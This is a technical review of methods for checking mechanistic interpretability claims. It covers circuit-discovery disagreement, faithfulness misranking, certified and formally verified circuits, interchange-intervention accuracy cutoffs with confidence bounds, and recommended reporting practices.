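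| Connections | Circuits found | Pairs with different claims | Same, for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

About 45% of all same-size pairs of circuits with fewer than 5,000 connections led to different claims. The average is low because pairs of the largest circuits always led to the same claim.

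The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. Across all sizes, random circuits were more consistent than discovered ones (67.7% of random pairs differed, compared with 73.2% of discovered pairs). At equal sizes, discovered circuits were more consistent (42.3% of random pairs differed, compared with 27.5% of discovered pairs). Mahale concludes that discovered circuits carry some information, but the table shows that this advantage comes from the small circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random circuits were more consistent, because a random selection of that many connections touches nearly every component and so almost always leads to the same claim.

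Another limitation is that the threshold rule discarded specifications unevenly across the metrics. It discarded 0.3% of the specifications that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance falls when the circuit is removed, but 63% to 78% of those that used each of the other three metrics. Comprehensiveness therefore makes up 52% of the final sample instead of the planned 25%, and a different threshold rule could have produced a different rate of disagreement.

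Mahale proposes a rule for when a claim is supported consistently enough to file. A claim is *filable* at tolerance α if at least a share 1 − α of the specifications lead to it. The most common IOI claim followed from 41% of the specifications, while the loosest tolerance considered requires 80%. Analysts would also have to list the defensible choices with citations, publish the program that turns circuits into claims, and report what they discarded and the results at equal circuit sizes.

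With this rule, a regulator would not have to decide which analysis is correct. But agreement between analyses is not evidence that they are correct. Random circuits of 1,000 connections all lead to the same claim, so they would pass at any tolerance. The regulator would therefore need to combine the rule with a random baseline.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had pre-registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M, with criteria for success and failure, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

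### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

If everyone used the same metric, results would be more consistent, but the metric could still favor the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing circuits with the same number of connections.

Each circuit has two scores. The behavioral score is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 test prompts. For the greater-than task, it is instead how often the circuit's answer is a later year. The faithfulness score measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the model's on 100 other prompts. A pair of circuits is *misranked* if the one with the worse behavioral score has the higher faithfulness score.

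The researchers ran four search methods on IOI, greater-than, docstring and an acronym task. The table gives the results for replacing activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts.

| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average behavioral loss in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC, which removes connections one at a time | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
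| Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Picking at random would misrank about half the pairs with no tie on either score, so the more faithful circuit was usually the better one. The losses were also small, and with 100 test prompts one point is a single prompt, so some of these reversals could be sampling error. Other measures of faithfulness had similar misranking rates.

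Zero ablation was much less reliable. The researchers made variants of the published greater-than circuit by swapping some of its connections for others, then compared the variants in pairs. Zero ablation misranked 53% of these pairs, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness score behaved 26 points worse on average.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to *context distortion*. A component inside a circuit normally also receives signals from outside it. Ablation replaces those signals, giving the component a combination of inputs it would not receive in an ordinary run. A circuit that the model does use might score poorly because the replacements disrupt it, while another might score well because they happen not to.

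To test this account, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a behavioral difference of at least half a point whose misranking also appeared on the test prompts. They then restored the model's original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, covering 5% to 80% of the groups of connections that could be restored. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough.

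This shows that signals outside a circuit can determine which of two circuits scores higher. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because with up to 50 attempts per pair, a search could find a correction even if restoring signals reordered similar circuits more or less arbitrarily. A useful control would be to apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may also supply information the circuit would not have computed itself.

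A more basic objection is that the behavioral score also comes from an intervention. The researchers measured it while replacing activations outside the circuit, so context distortion can affect it too. In the score's favor, they found that the correct circuits in ten small models with known mechanisms scored at least 97%, and the published IOI circuit scored 99%. The published docstring circuit scored only 34%. They conclude that faithfulness can fail to identify the circuit with the better behavior, but they do not claim to know which circuit is closer to the true mechanism.

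### Different connections, same computation

An unstable set of connections would matter less if all the circuits computed the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* presents evidence for this from a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. The researchers divided words into four bands by their frequency in the model's training data. They ran ACDC three times on each band and on a mixed set, in five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

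Repeated searches on the same band gave different circuits, particularly in larger models. The average overlap between circuits (Jaccard index) fell from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. Yet circuits were on average 99% to 102% as accurate on prompts from another run as on prompts from their own. Connections found only in one band's circuits helped with the other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own. Interchange interventions gave further evidence that the model's representations of words from different bands are interchangeable.

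The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorized answer after another. In the six networks that used different components for the two rules, the tests detected differences in both connections and functions.

Mahale considers this the strongest objection to *Explanation Multiplicity* and responds by measuring whether the circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts, as they should if they were interchangeable. Two circuits both succeeded or both failed 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

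Kappa can be low even when the two studies do not conflict. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in all but the smallest model. Those circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, so they would have agreed on about 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. High raw agreement between accurate circuits is therefore weak evidence that they work in the same way. The stronger evidence for a shared mechanism is that circuits and connections transfer between sets of prompts.

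The studies also differed in what they varied and in the quality of their circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the words and mostly kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the ablation, metric and size, which can change what a circuit has to explain. Mahale used EAP and related methods, and average accuracy ranged from 51% for some sizes to 95% for others. In the copying task, EAP-IG recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the larger Pythia models at sizes where ACDC recovered 79% to 99%. Copying may also be an unusually uniform task. It closely resembles the sequence task on which all nine pairs transferred in Rai and colleagues' experiments.

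### Certified circuits

Researchers can also try to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with any search method, in three steps:

1. Delete each prompt with probability p and run the search on the rest. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Keep a component or connection if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, after allowing for sampling error. Exclude it if it is absent from more than a share τ.
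3. If neither condition holds, make no decision about it and leave it out of the final circuit.

The decisions in step 2 come with a guarantee. With high confidence, they stay the same after up to r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces a prompt, and r is the largest whole number for which

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

An edited prompt has no effect on a run that deletes it. A run deletes all r edited prompts with probability pʳ, so the edits can change a connection's share by at most 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one edit could lower the share from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority, but two could lower it to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one edit. At the same τ, covering 59 edits would require deleting 99% of the prompts in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

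In GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the search method, the certified circuits had 58% fewer connections than ordinary ones on IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than, with 100% accuracy in every case. On a shifted set of prompts, they were 40% smaller on IOI and 80% smaller on greater-than, and at least as accurate as the ordinary circuits. Anani and colleagues infer that most of the unstable connections were unnecessary.

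The guarantee covers changes to the prompts but not to the ablation, the metric or the search method. In the IOI multiverse, fixing the sample of prompts reduced disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the metric reduced it by 14 points. Certification would therefore probably do little to reduce the disagreements Mahale measured, although it addresses the resampling problem that Méloux and colleagues found. It also does not cover connections left undecided in step 3, which could enter the circuit after an edit.

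### Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing

Direct replications of results based on IIA or causal scrubbing seem to be rare. Miller and colleagues left tests like causal scrubbing out of their comparison because such tests often need too much compute to be practical. The closest thing to a replication of an IIA result is Sutter and colleagues' work on hierarchical equality, where a layer's score depended on the alignment map.

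The evidence about circuits therefore applies to IIA only by analogy. An IIA experiment doesn't require a choice between zero and average ablation, but the researcher still chooses the prompts, the rule for pairing bases with sources, the layer, the size of the subspace, the alignment map and the number of training runs. A multiverse analysis could vary all of these for one hypothesized algorithm and report how often that algorithm scored higher than the alternatives.

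## How high a score must be

Even 100% interchange intervention accuracy does not by itself show that a network implements an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% on language models that could not do the task, and incompatible algorithms can get equal scores. A cutoff can still be used to judge whether an algorithm predicts the results of a stated kind of intervention well enough for a stated purpose. Researchers need other evidence to rule out rival algorithms and to check that the score is not due to a flexible alignment map.

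Researchers do not seem to have agreed on a minimum score for claiming that a network implements an algorithm. Wu and colleagues say one is "licensed to claim" that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation when the match is exact, but they then use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as a graded measure. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, call the field's standards for judging interpretations ad hoc. Their own definition allows an error of ε, but they let the researcher choose its size.

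### Rules for setting a cutoff

The simplest rule is a round number, such as the 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 that Asiaee uses. A researcher who announces the number before the experiment can't adjust it to fit the result. But the same number can be hard to reach in one experiment and easy in another. Suppose two studies of hierarchical equality both report an IIA of 95% for P. If P is true half the time in the first study and about 5% of the time in the second, a site that does nothing scores 50% in the first and about 90% in the second.

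| | Do-nothing site scores 50% | Do-nothing site scores 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that should change the answer, out of 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Failures at an IIA of 95% | 50 | 50 |
| Success rate on swaps that should change the answer, if all failures are among them | 90% | 50% |
| IIA needed to raise that success rate to 90% | 95% | 99% |

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* avoided this problem by calculating success rates only from swaps that changed the output. This is much like reporting sensitivity without invariance.

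Another rule requires a score to exceed a baseline by some margin. This rules out do-nothing sites and, if the baseline is a randomized network, some artifacts of the search. But the rule is easy to meet. In the Alpaca experiment, even the two algorithms that Wu and colleagues rejected beat their baselines by about 12 points. A margin over the best rival algorithm is more informative, though it covers only the rivals tested.

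A fixed cutoff also penalizes networks that make mistakes, because their task accuracy roughly limits their IIA. An alternative rule could require 95% of the distance from the baseline to this ceiling. For a network that answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with a baseline of 50%, that means an IIA of 59.5%. This rule lets researchers study imperfect networks, but a short distance is hard to measure precisely. With 500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 59.5% extends about four points either way, or roughly 40% of the distance. The algorithm would also not explain the network's mistakes.

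The cost of a wrong explanation can provide a reason for choosing one number over another. Suppose an engineer uses the algorithm to predict what a network will do. Each correct prediction is worth B, each wrong one costs L, and the error rate is e. Relying on the algorithm is worthwhile if (1 − e)B is greater than eL, which means

e < B / (B + L)

If a wrong prediction does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the algorithm has to be right more than 95% of the time. If it does 999 times as much harm, the algorithm has to be right more than 99.9% of the time, and establishing that takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Researchers seldom know how these harms and benefits compare. They also have to measure the error rate on the interventions that will matter in use, which may differ from those in the test. If someone may deliberately look for inputs on which the algorithm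 fails, the engineer needs a guarantee about the worst case.

### The lower bound has to clear the cutoff

The lower confidence bound, not just the observed score, has to reach the cutoff, whichever rule sets it. A one-sided bound is enough, because the researcher only needs to know that the true IIA is not too low. The table shows exact 95% lower bounds for 500 independent pairs, with the sample size fixed in advance.

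| Agreements out of 500 | Observed IIA | Lower bound | Establishes 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 96.0% | 94.2% | No |
| 483 | 96.6% | 94.9% | No |
| 484 | 96.8% | 95.2% | Yes |
| 485 | 97.0% | 95.4% | Yes |

If the true IIA were exactly 95%, a sample of 500 would contain at least 480 agreements about 18% of the time and at least 485 about 2% of the time.

An algorithm whose true IIA is only slightly above the cutoff will therefore often fail the test. If the true IIA is 96%, a researcher needs about 2,700 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 95%. A narrow failure on a small sample justifies running a larger study on new pairs but doesn't justify lowering the cutoff.

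### Compact proofs of accuracy

A proof can replace the sample. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They found that each model's single attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. They used this explanation to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy from its weights.

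These proofs, unlike an ordinary ablation, assume that the unexplained parts of a network take the worst possible values. A proof that relies more on the explanation needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (the true accuracy) |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
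| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement in how errors combine | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. When the researchers simplified several of a model's matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice.

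These proofs bound a model's accuracy, and running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation. The evidence for the explanation is therefore that it makes a short proof possible. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for models that fit the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation. Compact proofs can be used to compare explanations, but they don't set a threshold for claiming that a network implements an algorithm.

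### Formal verification of circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits in small image classifiers. An ordinary search removes a component if the circuit still matches the network on sampled images, but theirs also requires proof that the match holds for every image close to the samples. The proof comes from a verifier, a program that analyzes a whole region of inputs at once. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than a chosen tolerance within that region.

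| Images | Ordinary circuits that matched throughout the region | Time per ordinary search | Time per verified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 612 seconds |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 180 seconds |

All the verified circuits matched throughout the region, as the method requires, and were only slightly larger. In a second experiment, the researchers let the activations outside the circuit take any values that nearby images could produce. Circuits from searches with zero or average ablation passed this test 33% to 63% of the time. The guarantees cover small neighborhoods of particular images and apply to the circuit's outputs, not to an algorithm it might run.

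In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) looked for exact circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The model had to choose the closing quotation mark or bracket that matched the opening one. Somani selected circuits that were right on every development prompt, then tested each once on new prompts. One bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 prompts, and another, from a search with more data, was right on 255 of 256. A third was right on all 512, but it included all 144 attention heads. A quotation-mark circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512. This establishes at least 99% agreement at one-sided 95% confidence, but the single failure rules out an exact match.

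Somani therefore built a circuit that a computer could verify by removing the model's normalization steps, replacing the attention in the circuit with a short symbolic program, and retraining only the program's connections to the rest of the model. The final circuit has three connections. It provably chooses the right quotation mark on all 1,280 listed prompts, even if every number in its final activations shifts by up to 0.01. Running the circuit would have been enough to show that it chooses correctly without those shifts, so the proof mainly adds the guarantee that it still does with them.

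The proof applies to the rebuilt model. Somani does not claim that the original model runs the program, and the original had another way to get the answer. When Somani removed the two attention heads in question, the original model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

For larger models, the available guarantees are weaker. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how closely sparse autoencoders and similar networks reproduce a language model's activations. For each sentence, they defined a region of activations that includes versions of the sentence with synonyms, and calculated an upper bound on the autoencoder's error in that region. In GPT-2, the bound grew in later layers. The largest errors they found also grew, so loose proofs can't fully explain the bound's growth.

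Retraining one autoencoder with the bound as part of its objective cut the bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. Some of this instability probably comes from the model, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of single-synonym replacements. The proofs also treat each layer separately, since current verifiers can't handle the whole model.

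A worst-case standard makes sense where a single failure would be unacceptable. As a general requirement, it would currently exclude nearly every claim about an unmodified language model. It also can't distinguish between algorithms that agree on every allowed intervention.

### Whether to say "implements"

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger et al.) defines implementation as an exact relation, so a network either implements an algorithm or does not. Readers then don't have to ask how much error a claim allows. Exact claims can also be combined without adding error. If every step of an algorithm matches the network exactly, so does the whole sequence, whereas ten steps that are each wrong on 1% of inputs could together be wrong on 10%.

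Palumbo and colleagues allow for errors but check whether they build up. They divide the network and the algorithm into matching steps and require four kinds of agreement, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

- The values read from the network after each step match those the algorithm has computed from the input.
- Each step of the algorithm, given the values read from the network just before it, produces the values read just after it.
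- The network's output stays the same if the algorithm computes everything up to a given step.
- The network's output stays the same if the algorithm computes only that step.

In the small equality network, for example, a researcher could compute P and Q with the algorithm, write (0, 0) for True and (1, 0) for False into each pair of neurons, and check the answer. Unlike the first two requirements, IIA does not directly check internal values.

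The argument against requiring a perfect score is that the word "implements" would then hardly ever apply. In their paper on distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues consider perfect abstraction unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks, and describe an IIA of α as an "α-on-average" approximate abstraction. An inexact algorithm can also be useful, just as a calculator with a rare fault is.

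Reporting how closely an algorithm matches the network, and on which inputs, gives more information than a yes or no. Requiring a closer match can shrink the domain of inputs that the algorithm covers. In the logic task of Pîslar and colleagues, a single algorithm could cover all the inputs at a required IIA of 80%, but at most half of them at 100%. The domain should be defined by a rule that someone could apply to a new input, not just by a list of inputs.

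It is probably clearest to say that a network "implements" an algorithm only when the two match exactly on a stated domain, the match has been proved or checked in every case, and there is a stated limit on the alignment map. For anything else, a phrase such as "predicts the output after at least 95% of these interventions" is more accurate.

### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets no minimum score, but it does propose what a study should report. Applied to IIA, the recommendations look like this:

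| Report | For an IIA test | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The inputs, the swaps, the allowed algorithms and alignment maps, and the measure of error | Measuring something other than what the claim is about |
| Remaining error | 1 − IIA for the best allowed algorithm | Accepting the best of several bad explanations |
| Identifiability | Other algorithms or sites that fit equally well | Presenting one of many explanations as the only one |
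| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, and the variation across seeds, data and settings | Mistaking luck for a result |
| Null comparisons | The same search on randomized networks or shuffled labels | Crediting the network with what the method produced |
| Scope | The kind of claim, its assumptions and the alternatives still open | Claiming more than the test covered |

Researchers could still choose a target that favors their preferred algorithm, but readers could see the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

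Morcos and Leavitt (2020) made a similar call earlier in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, arguing that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures. They cited experiments in which many methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produced nearly the same picture after researchers randomized the network's weights. They recommended measuring effects instead of inspecting examples, checking that explanations help people, and above all stating hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

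The claim that neurons that respond to one particular feature are the "foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them would not show that they matter. A better hypothesis predicts that ablating them will reduce accuracy. The strongest version predicts how the size of the reduction will vary, and identifies which result would instead favor a rival account in which each feature is spread over many neurons.

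### A weak and a strong write-up

The following claims about a hierarchical equality network are invented. A weak write-up might read:

> The network implements the hierarchical equality algorithm. Interchange interventions on its first layer reach an accuracy of 95%.

A reader can't tell what a do-nothing site would score, how many swaps the researchers ran, whether they chose the layer for its high score, or how well the copying algorithm did. No particular result would have refuted the claim. A stronger version might read:

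> The P-and-Q algorithm predicts the network's answer after at least 95% of swaps of P, of Q, and of both from separate sources, for objects absent from training and with P and Q each true half the time. The researchers chose the cutoff before the test. A lower bound under 95% for any kind of swap, or a similar score for the copying algorithm, would have counted against the claim. The researchers learned a rotation on one set of inputs, chose the layer and the number of directions on a second, and ran 500 tests of each kind of swap on new inputs, using no input twice. The network agreed with the algorithm on 492 swaps of P, 489 of Q and 485 of both, which gives one-sided 95% lower bounds of 97.1%, 96.4% and 95.4%. A do-nothing site would score 50% on each, and the network answered every ordinary test input correctly. The same search reached 52% for the copying algorithm and at most 61% on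 20 networks with random weights (p = 0.048). A search for a single object's identity inside the site for P reached 51%. In 27 of the 34 failures, c and d were different objects that the network receives as nearly identical lists of numbers. Swaps succeeded on 64% of the 75 tests with such inputs and on 99.5% of the other 1,425. With this alignment, the match is approximate. The tests did not cover nonlinear alignment maps, and they do not rule out a backup mechanism that acts only on other inputs.

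The researchers don't need to correct for running three tests, because the claim requires all three to pass. If the true IIA for one kind of swap is below 95%, that test has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of wrongly accepting the claim is also at most 5%.

The failures also suggest a narrower claim with a higher score, that the algorithm predicts 99% of swaps when c and d are either identical or clearly different. The researchers would have to define "clearly different" and, because they found this restriction in the test data, test the new claim on fresh inputs.
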